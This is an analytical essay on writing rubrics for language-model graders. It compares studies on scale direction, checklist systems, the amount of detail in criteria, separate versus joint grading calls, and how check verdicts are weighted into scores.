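Reversing the scale reduced agreement in 34 of the 35 combinations of grader and benchmark. GPT-5.4's gap was near zero on some benchmarks but reached 16 points on the one with a ten-point scale. A likely reason for the drop is that models have seen many more scales on which a high number is good. Few developers would use a reversed scale, but the result suggests that a score on an ordinary scale can also partly reflect the model's associations with the number, however carefully the author wrote the anchors. Kim and colleagues tested only models, and people might make mistakes on a reversed scale too.

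### How RULERS tries to fix the transfer

RULERS works in three steps. First, a language model converts the human rubric into a specification with several traits, 20 checklist items, descriptions of the score levels and rules about evidence. The software locks this specification and uses it for every response. For one set of school essays, the model divided the original rubric's single scale from 1 to 6 into four traits: the writer's position, use of evidence, organisation and language.

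Second, the grader marks each checklist item 0 for absent, 1 for partly present or 2 for clearly present, and cites evidence. For local matters such as spelling, it must quote a sentence, and the software checks that the sentence appears in the response. For broader matters such as organisation, it gives a longer passage or a short diagnosis with supporting quotations. If no quotation could settle an item, the grader lowers its confidence or refers the response to a person. The marks for each trait are then added and converted to a score from 1 to 6. For example, marks of 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 total 6 out of a possible 10, which is 60% of the way from 1 to 6, or a score of 4.

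The third step uses 200 responses that people have already scored. RULERS fits a regression relating the trait scores and a few other signals to the human scores. It then matches the two distributions, so that a response ranked above 70% of those 200 gets roughly the score at the same point in the human ranking.

Hong and colleagues follow one essay, which urges readers to join the Seagoing Cowboys programme, through the whole process. The grader quoted the student's recommendation as evidence of a clear position and the misspelling "oppurtunity" as evidence of weak language control. The four trait scores were 4, 4, 3 and 3, which average 3.5. Calibration gave a final score of 4, the same as the human score.

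Their main comparison uses quadratic-weighted kappa with human scores. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini:

| Task | Original rubric, one score | Same, with calibration | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| School essays (ASAP 2.0) | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Summaries (SummHF) | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Essays by English learners (DREsS) | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Text written from data (WebNLG) | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

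Calibration alone helped on every task, but RULERS did better, particularly on essays. Across four graders and four tasks, RULERS beat all four simpler methods in 14 of 16 combinations. In the other two, CheckEval, a method based on checklist questions, did better on summaries with the two Llama graders. The calibration set needs to be large enough. With only 100 scored summaries, GPT-4o-mini reached 0.37 with the original rubric and calibration, but 0.34 with RULERS.

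The comparison with calibration alone is also not quite fair, because in the essay example RULERS's regression received essay length along with the trait scores, while the regressions for the simpler methods received only their final scores. Longer school essays often get higher marks, so some of the gain may come from length rather than a better reading of the rubric.

It is also hard to say which step matters most. Removing any one step lowered kappa on all four tasks, but most drops were small compared with their margins of error. The clearest drop was on WebNLG, where kappa fell from 0.61 to 0.50 without distribution matching. All the graders were from the GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 generation, so stronger models might gain less from this much structure.

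Locking a rubric makes the reading consistent, but not necessarily correct. When Hong and colleagues had a model convert the summary rubric three times, the number of items that needed only a sentence as evidence varied widely, averaging 11.7 out of 20 with a standard deviation of 7.2. The software will apply whichever version it locks to every response, including any misreading in that version. The check on quotations can also miss a misreading. In the C31 case, Haiku quoted the offending questions accurately, so the check would have found nothing wrong.

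### Why concrete criteria transfer better

Some criteria require fewer decisions from the reader than others. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) examines whether chatbots' descriptions of themselves match their behaviour. To measure the behaviour, 151 people and three models rated the same 300 responses on five statements, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

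The table gives intraclass correlations (ICC), which are higher when more of the variation in scores comes from the responses rather than the raters. Contreras calculated the columns somewhat differently, so the figures are best compared within each column.

| Statement about the chatbot | Among people | Among models | People and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held back from fully engaging (guardedness) | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
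| Gave more information than the user asked for (verbosity) | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Responded to the user's specific situation (responsiveness) | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Took an original approach (boldness) | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Deferred to the user instead of offering its own judgment (deference) | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.12 |

A reader can judge guardedness by looking for a refusal, an evasion or a missing part of the answer. To judge deference, the reader must first decide what the chatbot should have done. Suppose a user asks where to eat, and the chatbot lists three restaurants and leaves the choice to the user. Readers may disagree about whether that is deference or a normal answer, and each has to supply a rule because the statement doesn't include one. The models also agreed least with one another on deference, which suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the criterion rather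 than from a difference between people and models.

The pattern covers only five statements, and Contreras treats the ordering as descriptive. Responsiveness doesn't fit the pattern neatly, since people agreed with one another least on that statement but agreed fairly well with the models. The sample also deliberately included a wide range of responses, which tends to raise agreement.

A criterion can be concrete even if a program could not grade it by counting words. Contreras counted phrases such as "I can't" and "consult a doctor" as signs of refusal, but people gave lower guardedness ratings to chatbots that used more of them (a correlation of −0.42). Length can also mislead a model grader. Across the 25 chatbots, words per response correlated at 0.87 with the models' verbosity ratings but at 0.44 with people's. The verbosity statement was about information the user had not asked for,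 and a long answer to a broad question may contain none. The models seem to have relied heavily on length, so people and models may have read the statement differently even though their ratings agreed fairly well.

### The limits of human readers

People depart from rubrics in their own ways. One is the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences the scores on separate criteria, so that a fluent answer also gets high marks for accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch cite research on halo effects in human rating going back to 1920, and recent work that found related effects in model graders. This is one reason they had models judge each criterion separately.

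One way to test for a halo effect is to check whether scores on different criteria move together more than they should. The close match between HelpSteer2's human labels for correctness and helpfulness may be partly a halo effect, although correct answers really are more helpful. RULERS tries to prevent the effect in models by forbidding identical scores on every trait unless the grader can justify them. That rule could also lead graders to give different scores without good reason, since some essays are equally good on every trait.

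Fatigue and memory should affect people more than models. A rater late in a long shift may read less carefully, and few people could remember all of a set of guidelines as long as Google's. Raters are likely to work from a remembered summary and look up only the cases that seem difficult. A model doesn't tire, and it can receive the full text with every response it grades. But it may still ignore part of that text, as when the small models ignored the rule about elephants.

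There is little evidence on these two limits because the comparisons of people and models described so far measured neither. Developers could test for fatigue by having raters score the same responses early and late in a shift. They could test for memory by comparing raters who must consult the guidelines for each response with raters who work from recall. Neither limit is likely to explain the low agreement among people in Contreras's study, because each person rated only two practice responses and seven others, using five one-sentence statements.

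## How much detail should a criterion contain?

When readers disagree about a criterion, the obvious remedy is to add detail. But "detail" can mean at least four things, and they don't have the same effect. Take the second criterion in the rice rubric, "Gives a time limit for keeping rice in the fridge". An author could expand it in any of these ways:

| Kind of detail | Rewritten criterion |
|---|---|
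| More words | "The response clearly and explicitly gives the user a time limit for how long the user can keep the cooked rice in the fridge" |
| Examples | "Gives a time limit for keeping rice in the fridge (e.g. 'eat it within a day', 'throw it out after 24 hours')" |
| Background context | "Gives a time limit for keeping rice in the fridge. Some bacteria survive cooking and can multiply slowly even in the cold, so the user needs to know when to throw the rice away" |
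| Narrower scope | "Tells the user to eat refrigerated rice within 24 hours" |

Suppose a chatbot answers, "Eat it soon." The extra words don't help much in deciding whether "soon" is a time limit. The examples suggest that it isn't, because both name a period. The background context also suggests that it isn't, because the user still wouldn't know when to throw the rice away.

Suppose the answer is, "It keeps for three days." That meets the original criterion and should meet the first three rewrites, but it fails the fourth. Narrowing the scope changes what the criterion requires, while the other kinds of detail are meant only to clarify it. Authors often add several kinds at once, which makes it hard to tell which one changed the scores.

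### The ResearchRubrics experiments

The most direct evidence comes from Sharma and colleagues, who varied the criteria in their benchmark for AI research agents. The benchmark has 101 prompts, on subjects from history to consumer purchases, and 2,593 criteria. People wrote and reviewed all the criteria without a language model's help. Agents from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity each wrote a report for every prompt. Nine annotators judged the 303 reports; they were experts in that they had strong technical backgrounds and skill in designing tasks, though they weren't specialists in each subject. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the same reports.

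Many of the original criteria contained a short list of examples in brackets. In one experiment, a language model deleted these lists and left the rest of the text alone. In another, a language model expanded each original criterion into a single sentence of about 100 words. The table gives macro F1 with the human labels:

| Verdicts | Report written by | Examples removed | Original criteria | Expanded by a model |
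|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | Perplexity | 0.696 | 0.724 | 0.508 |
| Two levels | Google | 0.733 | 0.760 | 0.564 |
| Two levels | OpenAI | 0.709 | 0.721 | 0.528 |
| Three levels | Perplexity | 0.523 | 0.559 | 0.371 |
| Three levels | Google | 0.539 | 0.567 | 0.417 |
| Three levels | OpenAI | 0.532 | 0.557 | 0.387 |

Including examples raised agreement by 1 to 4 points, while expanding the criteria lowered it by 15 to 22 points. The scores for the original criteria are identical to Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores in the main comparison, so both experiments seem to cover one grader rather than three.

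The gain from examples is small, and Sharma and colleagues give no margins of error. The gain also includes the effect of keeping definitions, because the instructions for deleting examples included a list introduced by "i.e.", which defines a term rather than illustrating it. Deleting such a list also removed part of the requirement.

The loss from expansion is large but hard to interpret. With two levels, a grader that guessed at random and passed the same share of items as people did would have a macro F1 of about 0.50, so the expanded criteria brought agreement close to chance. A grader could get that score by misunderstanding the criteria, or by understanding them perfectly and applying a stricter standard than people do. For example, suppose people pass 60 of 100 items, while the grader passes only 15 of those 60 and fails everything else. People agree with every pass it gives, but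 macro F1 is 0.52.

The expanded criteria may well have been stricter. Sharma and colleagues told the model to preserve each criterion's meaning, but also to add missing information, specific facts and "clear boundary conditions". These instructions conflict, because adding a fact that the report must contain adds a requirement. They also mix all four kinds of detail, so we can't tell from the result which kind was harmful.

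Sharma and colleagues don't say which version of the criteria the annotators used, but it was probably the original. If so, the annotators and the grader applied different rubrics in the expanded condition, and the drop in agreement partly reflects how much the rewriting changed the criteria. A second set of human labels, made with the expanded criteria, would separate that effect from any difficulty in reading 100-word sentences. If people also became stricter with the long version, human-model agreement might recover, although the rubric would no longer measure what its authors intended.

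The same doubt applies to the gain from examples. If the annotators saw the examples, deleting them from the grader's copy left the grader with less information than the annotators had. The experiments are therefore better evidence for giving annotators and graders the same text than for any particular amount of detail.

Sharma and colleagues also compared three levels of verdict with two, counting "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied" to form the two-level scale. Macro F1 was 16 to 22 points higher with two levels for all three graders. They conclude that partial credit introduces ambiguity, but random guessing would score about 17 points higher with two levels (0.50 rather than 0.33). Merging the levels also removes some disagreements, such as when a person chose "partially satisfied" and the model chose "not satisfied".

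This comparison is weak evidence that graders read two-level criteria better. It does suggest that partial credit was unnecessary for ranking the agents, because Google's came first, OpenAI's second and Perplexity's third with or without it. The scores did change, with Perplexity's falling from 56.6% to 48.7% when partly satisfied criteria earned nothing.

### How detail can mislead

Adding details that each look harmless can narrow a criterion's scope without the author noticing. Suppose the rice criterion required only a time limit, and a rewrite adds a fridge temperature, a sealed container and a reason for the limit. It is now a compound criterion, one that demands several things at once. If 80% of the answers with a time limit satisfy each addition, and the additions are independent, only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% of the answers that used to pass still do.

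Detail can also shift a rubric's emphasis. In *EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026), a language model learns to write a rubric for each prompt, and the training rewards rubrics that help a small grader score the better of two responses higher. For a prompt about the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the model initially wrote five criteria of equal weight, four of them about formulas, method and explanation. After training, it put 80% of the weight on one criterion, which required "the correct maximum area of 144" and mentioned the given perimeter.

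The new criterion is much easier to apply because the grader no longer has to solve the problem. But a response that gives only the number 144 would probably earn about 80% of the marks, compared with 20% under the first rubric. That suits a rubric that only checks the answer, but not one that judges explanations. The grader also relies on the author's arithmetic, so if the rubric gave 140 as the area, the grader would reward the wrong answer.

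Emphasis can shift within a criterion as well. If one short clause states the requirement and eighty words describe possible ways to meet it, a reader may start to grade on those methods instead of the requirement. Sharma and colleagues suggest that distorted emphasis and drift in meaning likely caused the large drop they reported, though they didn't test this explanation.

Examples create a different problem, because a reader may treat them as a complete list. As one illustration of what to delete, Sharma and colleagues used a numbered list of sources: the National Library of Medicine, a US health database called CDC Wonder, and publications from well-known universities. They regarded these as examples, but a grader could reasonably conclude that no other source was acceptable and fail a report that cited the World Health Organization.

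They guarded against this mistake by stating in the grading prompt that the lists of correct answers were "not exhaustive". The small gain from examples may not hold without such a warning. Graders can also make the opposite mistake and apply an example too broadly, as the models did in the pilots by Ibrahim and colleagues.

Examples are probably most useful when the reader would otherwise have to decide where the line between pass and fail falls. In ResearchRubrics, Sharma and colleagues found that human raters and model graders disagreed slightly more often on criteria about references and synthesis of information than on other criteria. They suggest that models find it hard to judge what counts as an adequate mention of a source or argument. One example that barely passes and another that barely fails would help, while three that obviously pass might add nothing.

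### When a short rubric does as well

Some graders do about as well with a much shorter rubric. The clearest case is *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring* (Yoshida, 2025), which used 12,100 essays from TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. Four models scored every essay under three conditions: the official 375-word rubric, a 78-word version that Yoshida wrote, and no rubric beyond an instruction to rate the essay from 0 to 5.

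For Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 70B, the full rubric raised quadratic-weighted kappa by less than 0.01 over the short one. GPT-4o-mini showed no significant difference between the two. All three models did better with either rubric than with none. Gemini 1.5 Flash, however, agreed best with the experts when it had no rubric and worst with the full one, because it gave higher scores as the rubric got longer. Yoshida suggests that long prompts may have reduced its ability to follow instructions.

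The short rubric still described every level from 0 to 5. Level 3, for example, was an essay on the right topic that "lacks depth or clarity", uses a narrow range of language and contains some mistakes. So the experiment mostly shows that graders can use a rubric with many of the words removed, not that they can grade without anchors.

The test was also coarser than the full rubric. The public labels have only three levels, so Yoshida counted scores of 4 and 5 as high, 3 as medium and lower scores as low. Wording that helped a grader tell a 4 from a 5 therefore could not improve the result.

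Even with the full rubric, kappa was only about 0.6, compared with 0.8 to 0.9 between experts in earlier work that Yoshida cites. The other 297 words didn't supply what the graders lacked, which may partly have been practice with real essays. *Inside the Scorer* (2026), a study of how models represent rubrics internally, describes an English test called BESTEP whose human raters use the publicly available rubrics. Before live scoring, the raters also attend workshops where they work with real test responses. A model given only the rubric has no such examples.

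An older experiment covers a wider range of criteria. Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, tested models from 2023 and 2024 on 34 criteria from eight collections of human ratings. The collections included news summaries, stories, conversations and step-by-step reasoning. The shortest prompt simply asked the model to rate quality from 1 to 5. The next added the criterion's name, such as "Logicality", and the longest also had a definition and a description of each level. The table gives the average correlation with human scores:

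| Grader | "Rate the quality" | Criterion's name | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

For GPT-4 Turbo, the criterion's name alone raised the correlation by 0.054, and the rest of the rubric added only 0.001. The full rubric's effect varied by task. Averaged over the models, it raised the correlation from 0.262 to 0.318 on one collection of stories, from 0.273 to 0.340 on another, and from 0.349 to 0.392 on step-by-step reasoning. The gain was less than 0.01 on news summaries, and there was none on conversations. A plausible reason is that the models' default standard for a fluent summary was already fairly conventional, but they needed the rubric to define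 what the raters meant by a surprising story.

Murugadoss and colleagues also tried scoring text without a criterion, using perplexity, which measures how unexpected a piece of text is to a model. Familiar-looking text has low perplexity. On criteria about writing quality, perplexity had a correlation of 0.51 with human scores, compared with 0.44 for models prompted to grade. A short rubric can therefore appear to work because the grader's general preferences in prose resemble the raters'. That resemblance would be a poor reason to trust the same grader with a criterion that departs from ordinary good writing.

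All these models are well behind current ones, so the sizes of the gains are mainly of historical interest. But the difference between familiar and unfamiliar standards fits the codebook results, in which small models often did not apply special definitions of common words. A familiar standard may need only a name, while an unusual one needs a definition and a test of whether the grader follows it.

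### Do smaller graders need more precise criteria?

Shan and Shao (2026) write in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that smaller graders may need more precise rubrics, while larger ones can tolerate coarser criteria. They base this on EvoLM, but the evidence there is thin.

Training made the rubrics in EvoLM more specific. For a writing task, the untrained model produced the criterion "Keyword Frequency", without naming the keyword or the frequency. The trained model's version was "Each paragraph contains the keyword 'innovation' at least twice", with a further clause about forbidden words. Across 100 prompts, bare labels of 40 characters or fewer fell from 21.9% of criteria to 0.3%, and the share of criteria that contained a specific expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%.

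Li and colleagues then gave both sets of rubrics to graders of different sizes and measured how often each grader preferred the better response. These are the average accuracies on two benchmarks:

| Grader | RewardBench 2, untrained → trained rubrics | JudgeBench, untrained → trained rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.2% → 46.0% | 36.6% → 44.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.7% → 62.4% | 49.3% → 63.4% |
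| OLMo-3-7B | 40.5% → 43.9% | 37.9% → 40.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 30.1% → 28.7% | 22.2% → 35.8% |

These results don't support the claim that smaller graders depend more on precision. Qwen3-1.7B gained less than Qwen3-8B on both benchmarks, even though the training had fitted the rubrics to the 1.7B model. This isn't a clean test either, because the rubrics differed in weights and number of criteria as well as in precision.

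The idea that larger graders tolerate vagueness comes from another part of EvoLM, where Li and colleagues try to explain why the 1.7B grader produced a better policy than the larger graders did. They suggest, as "one possible explanation", that a grader that can handle vague criteria puts less pressure on the rubric writer to be precise, but they did not test this. Even if the explanation is right, it concerns how a model learns to write rubrics and is little evidence of what a small grader needs from a finished rubric.

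The results from Murugadoss and colleagues fit the claim somewhat better. Giving the grader the full rubric instead of only the criterion's name improved results by 0.058 for Llama 3 8B and 0.052 for Mistral, but only 0.018 for Llama 3 70B. Phi-3 Medium, which is also fairly small, got worse by 0.033. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* finds that weaker graders are highly sensitive to variations in the prompt when they check research reports and code. That is a reason to test wording more carefully on a small grader, including changes other than adding detail.

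A better experiment would use a vague and a precise version of each criterion, have people confirm that both versions accept the same responses, and give both to small and large graders. It should also separate the effect of precise wording from the effect of giving the grader knowledge it lacks. Adding "144" to a criterion helps a grader that can't do the calculation, but so would any other way of giving it the answer.

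### What detail does for people

Education research on human raters has focused more on whether to use a rubric than on how long to make it. Yoshida cites a 2007 review by Jonsson and Svingby, among others, to support the view that proper use of a rubric can make assessment more reliable and valid. Reddy and Andrade (2010), in *A review of rubric use in higher education*, likewise found that rubrics tend to lead raters to a fairly common interpretation of students' work, and identified clear and appropriate language as a central concern. Clear language can be brief or lengthy, so neither review establishes how much detail is best.

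*Confusing the Crowd* (Wu and Quinn, 2017) tested seven common guidelines for writing task instructions, such as giving examples, using bullet points and naming the tools to use. The study used Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. Workers had to extract information from a picture and enter it in a required form, including a shortened web address. One version of the instructions broke all seven guidelines, and seven more versions each followed one guideline and broke the others. Fifteen workers completed each version.

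None of the seven versions was significantly more accurate than the one that broke every guideline, but with so few workers and a single task, the experiment could easily have missed real effects. Its most useful result is that detail helped where it addressed a mistake workers were making. Many had forgotten to shorten the address, and the version that named the tools and the version that gave examples both dealt with that step. Each beat at least one of the other versions by 40 percentage points or more.

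The longest version of the instructions, at 199 words, explained which errors would lead to rejection and loss of pay. The others averaged about 91 words. Workers who previewed the task were 45 percentage points less likely to accept it with the long version than with the basic one. Wu and Quinn attribute the drop to length, but a list of reasons for not getting paid might put workers off even if it were short.

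A model grader can't refuse a long task, and the main direct effect of extra text is more computing. With Claude, Yoshida's prompts averaged 533 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) without a rubric, 665 with the short one and 1,077 with the full one. An author writing for both people and models may therefore want to keep the criteria short for people and move the examples into a training session. The model then won't have the examples unless someone also puts them in its prompt.

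## Does splitting a judgment into small checks help?

A rubric writer can split a criterion into several smaller ones instead of adding detail to it. To judge whether a summary is "fluent", a grader must consider grammar, formatting and readability together and decide how much each one matters, whereas checking that every word is spelled correctly involves only one thing. With small checks, the grader also doesn't have to decide how to score an answer that meets half of a compound criterion. Each result is recorded separately, so a developer can see which requirements an answer failed.

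Splitting also has drawbacks. A grader that checks one feature at a time may miss the context that makes the feature good or bad. For example, a two-line answer suits some questions and not others. Someone also has to choose a rule for combining the verdicts, and that choice can be arbitrary. Some guidelines for human raters deliberately avoid splitting. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a scoring guide for American school essays that tells raters to score their overall impression from a single reading. The guide lists typical features for each level, but warns that the list "cannot perfectly describe every response in a score point category".

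A checklist names the requirements and asks for a separate verdict on each. An experiment by Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, suggests that naming the requirements can matter more. They wrote security reports about made-up cloud systems, planted flaws in some of the reports, and had Claude models grade them. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave a free-form verdict, it passed every report that had left out an important finding. With six hand-written checks, it caught every flaw and still passed 95.8% of the correct reports. It did just as well without separate verdicts, when it read the same six checks as one paragraph and judged the report as a whole. It again caught every flaw, and it passed 97.9% of the correct reports.

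### Two checklist systems

*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) turns broad qualities into yes-or-no questions. People first divide each quality into parts, such as grammar and readability for fluency, and write a question for each part. People choose the parts because models that did this alone tended to mix up qualities such as fluency and coherence. GPT-4o then adds variations and more specific questions, and removes repetitive or irrelevant ones. For example, "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?" leads to a question about the spelling of names. The final score is the share of questions the grader answers "yes", so 15 out of 20 gives 0.75.

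Lee and colleagues had 12 graders judge summaries and chatbot replies with the method and with G-Eval, a common method that asks for one score per quality. Krippendorff's alpha between the graders rose from 0.09 with G-Eval to 0.48 on summaries, and from 0.06 to 0.45 on replies. The gain on replies was much smaller by Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for several graders, which rose from 0.34 to 0.45. Graders may find it easier to agree on "yes" or "no" than on a number, but in a further test Lee and colleagues found that the answer format did not explain the whole gain.

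The effect on agreement with people was less consistent. GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores on summaries rose from 0.32 to 0.50, while GPT-4 Turbo's rose only from 0.51 to 0.52. On replies, Mistral Small's correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.47.

CheckEval also reports a rare test in which people and models used the same checklist. Three annotators applied it to 20 summaries, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 to 0.73 with those of three large models. The annotators also judged 100 summaries for relevance, and agreement (kappa) fell only slightly, from 0.53 among the three people to 0.49 when the three models were included. The summaries were short, however. A long report may be clear in its first half and confused in its second, and a single "yes" or "no" about clarity can't record that difference.

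Autorubric takes splitting further by grading each criterion in a separate call. Rao and Callison-Burch tried it on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with six criteria, using Gemini 3 Flash as the grader. On response length, the grader matched the reference label 81% of the time, but it identified only 14% of the replies labelled too long, compared with 70% of those labelled too short. A developer who had only an overall quality score would probably have missed this fault.

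### Overall scores against separate criteria

Huynh and colleagues tested splitting on two tasks, with GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B as graders. For instruction following, they used 250 chatbot responses from the public InFoBench collection. Three experts had scored each response overall from 1 to 5 and answered yes-or-no questions about its instructions, such as whether every chapter in a list had a description. For essay scoring, they used three tasks from ASAP, a collection of American school essays. Trained raters had scored each essay as a whole, and different people later scored the essays on separate criteria.

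The graders' scores were weighted by probability. If a model gave a 60% probability to a score of 4 and 40% to a score of 5, its score was 4.4. Huynh and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares how two graders order every possible pair of responses:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(P - T_1)(P - T_2)}}$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs that both graders put in the same order, $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders, and $P$ is the total number of pairs. $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the numbers of pairs that each grader scored as ties. Without ties, a tau of 0.5 means the graders order 75% of pairs the same way.

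Huynh and colleagues used a bootstrap to test whether two versions of a rubric differed. They redrew the sample 1,000 times and recalculated the difference in tau each time. They called the difference significant if the middle 95% of those differences excluded zero, and they used a wider range when comparing three versions.

These are the results for instruction following:

| Version | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B |
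|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| Overall score, with three examples | 0.585 | 0.578 |
| All checks in one call | 0.167 | 0.166 |
| One call per check | 0.464 | 0.445 |
| One call per check, with three examples | 0.471 | 0.426 |

Sending all the checks in one call made the grading much worse. Huynh and colleagues found that the graders' probabilities leaned heavily towards "yes" when they answered many questions together. With separate calls, the answers looked more like people's. The two graders also agreed with each other least when all the checks were in one call, with a tau of 0.193, compared with 0.674 for separate calls and 0.752 for overall scores. So splitting the judgment did not increase agreement between these two graders, in contrast to the CheckEval results.

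The table also seems to show that one overall score beats separate checks, but that comparison is much weaker. The overall scores are compared with people's overall scores, and the checks with people's answers to the checks. Ties probably count against the checks too. Huynh and colleagues' description suggests that they compared the answers check by check. People could answer only "yes" or "no", which creates many ties, while a grader's probability-weighted scores rarely tie. If people answered "yes" 80% of the time, even a grader that ordered every untied pair correctly would reach a tau of only

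$$\sqrt{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2} = 0.57$$

For a five-level scale with every level used equally often, the ceiling would be 0.89. A tau of 0.464 on the checks could therefore reflect closer agreement than a tau of 0.536 on overall scores.

The graders also did much better where people agreed. With no examples, GPT-4o's tau for overall scores was 0.792 on responses that all three experts scored the same, 0.559 where two agreed and 0.220 where none did. Part of this gap may exist because people tend to agree on very good and very bad answers, which are also the easiest to rank.

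For the essays, Huynh and colleagues compared four versions. The edited version used separate calls, three scored examples and background information, such as an instruction to give credit for the work done in an unfinished essay. This table averages tau over the criteria for each task, five for the persuasive essays and four for each of the others:

| Essay task | Grader | Overall score | One call | Separate calls | Edited |
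|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive | GPT-4o | 0.437 | 0.439 | 0.449 | 0.535 |
| Persuasive | Llama | 0.576 | 0.520 | 0.539 | 0.520 |
| First reading task | GPT-4o | 0.695 | 0.655 | 0.658 | 0.675 |
| First reading task | Llama | 0.700 | 0.643 | 0.671 | 0.668 |
| Second reading task | GPT-4o | 0.629 | 0.582 | 0.575 | 0.620 |
| Second reading task | Llama | 0.666 | 0.573 | 0.613 | 0.625 |

GPT-4o agreed most closely with people under the edited version on all 13 criteria, and most of the gains were significant. The largest gains were on the persuasive essays, where tau for word choice, for example, rose from 0.439 with one call to 0.554. Llama benefited mainly from the separate calls. Adding the examples and background lowered its agreement on 7 of the 13 criteria, three of them significantly.

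Huynh and colleagues suggest that splitting helps when the overall rubric is complicated, as it was for the persuasive essays. GPT-4o's results fit this explanation, but Llama's do not, because its overall scores on those essays agreed with human scores better than its scores on any single criterion did. The overall and separate scores are again compared with different human scores, so small differences in agreement are weak evidence about whether splitting helps.

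Examples also mattered for the overall scores. Cutting the original essay rubrics' 10 to 18 examples to three lowered GPT-4o's tau from 0.437 to 0.387 on the persuasive essays, but raised it from 0.629 to 0.644 on the second reading task. The persuasive examples included explanations of their scores, while those for the second reading task did not, so a few unexplained examples may work as well as many.

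Only the model graders received the edited rubrics. All the human scores came from existing collections, so we don't know whether the same edits would have changed them. The gains make sense, because the added examples give the grader some of the practice with real essays that trained raters get. But the edited rubrics combined examples and background, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Both graders are also well behind current models, and the study covered only two kinds of task, both in English.

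### One call or many

One reason to separate the calls is the halo effect. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 2,377 essays in Portuguese and English. He measured how much a grader's scores on different criteria moved together after accounting for the quality of the essay and the grader's severity. Separate calls cut this leftover correlation roughly in half. He found no credible evidence that the models had a stronger halo effect than trained people.

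The order of the criteria may matter too. Huynh and colleagues found that when GPT-4o scored all the criteria for the first reading task in one call, its agreement with people fell from 0.696 on the first criterion to 0.595 on the third, language, then rose to 0.652 on the fourth. Agreement was also lowest on language when each criterion had a separate call, but the drop was much smaller, from 0.673 to 0.627. Language seems to be harder to grade, and its place in the list may have lowered agreement further.

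Still, separate calls don't always help. On the essays, they significantly improved Llama's agreement on 11 of the 13 criteria, but for GPT-4o they significantly improved agreement on six and worsened it on four. Lee and colleagues sent related questions together because a pilot had found no noticeable difference.

Newer graders seem less sensitive to this choice. When Asgari and colleagues placed the same checks in shorter and longer lists, 2.1% to 3.5% of the answers changed, compared with up to 3.2% when they just reran a rubric. In their study of decision models, Rao and Callison-Burch had the three language models grade all nine panels both ways, and their main conclusions stayed the same. The collapse to 0.167 may therefore be due more to older graders, and to scores based on their probabilities, than to checklists in general.

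Running ten checks separately takes ten model calls instead of one, but Rao and Callison-Burch note that the cost rises far less than the number of calls. A developer can grade a sample both ways and pay for separate calls only if the verdicts differ.

### Turning the checks back into a score

Even if every verdict is right, the final ranking can be wrong. Suppose a user asks, "I left cooked rice out overnight. Can I still eat it?" Four checks in the rubric are minor: whether the answer is under 100 words, sounds friendly, has no spelling mistakes and mentions the fridge. The fifth is whether the answer tells the user to throw the rice away.

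Answer A is short, friendly and well spelled. It recommends a few minutes in the microwave and putting any leftovers in the fridge. Answer B gives the right warning in a friendly way and mentions the fridge, but it is too long and misspells "bacteria". Answer C gives the same bad advice as A, rudely. In the weighted sum below, the warning has a weight of 6 and every other check a weight of 1:

| Answer | Minor checks met | Tells the user to throw it away | Simple ratio | Weighted sum |
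|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | No | 4/5 = 0.8 | 4/10 = 0.4 |
| B | 2 of 4 | Yes | 3/5 = 0.6 | 8/10 = 0.8 |
| C | 3 of 4 | No | 3/5 = 0.6 | 3/10 = 0.3 |

The simple ratio ranks the dangerous answer A first because it counts good spelling as much as food safety, while the weighted sum ranks B first. Any weight above 2 on the warning would put B ahead of A. But if an answer gave the warning and met none of the minor checks, the weight would have to be above 4. To guarantee that no answer can make up for a missing warning, the warning must weigh more than all the other checks together.

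Pareto dominance avoids weights by ranking one answer above another only if it does at least as well on every check and better on at least one. A beats C because it is friendlier and otherwise does equally well. But the rule can't rank B against either of them, since A and C each meet a check that B fails, and B gives a warning that they lack. The rule avoids putting A above B, but it also fails to put B above A, which is the comparison the developer cares about most.

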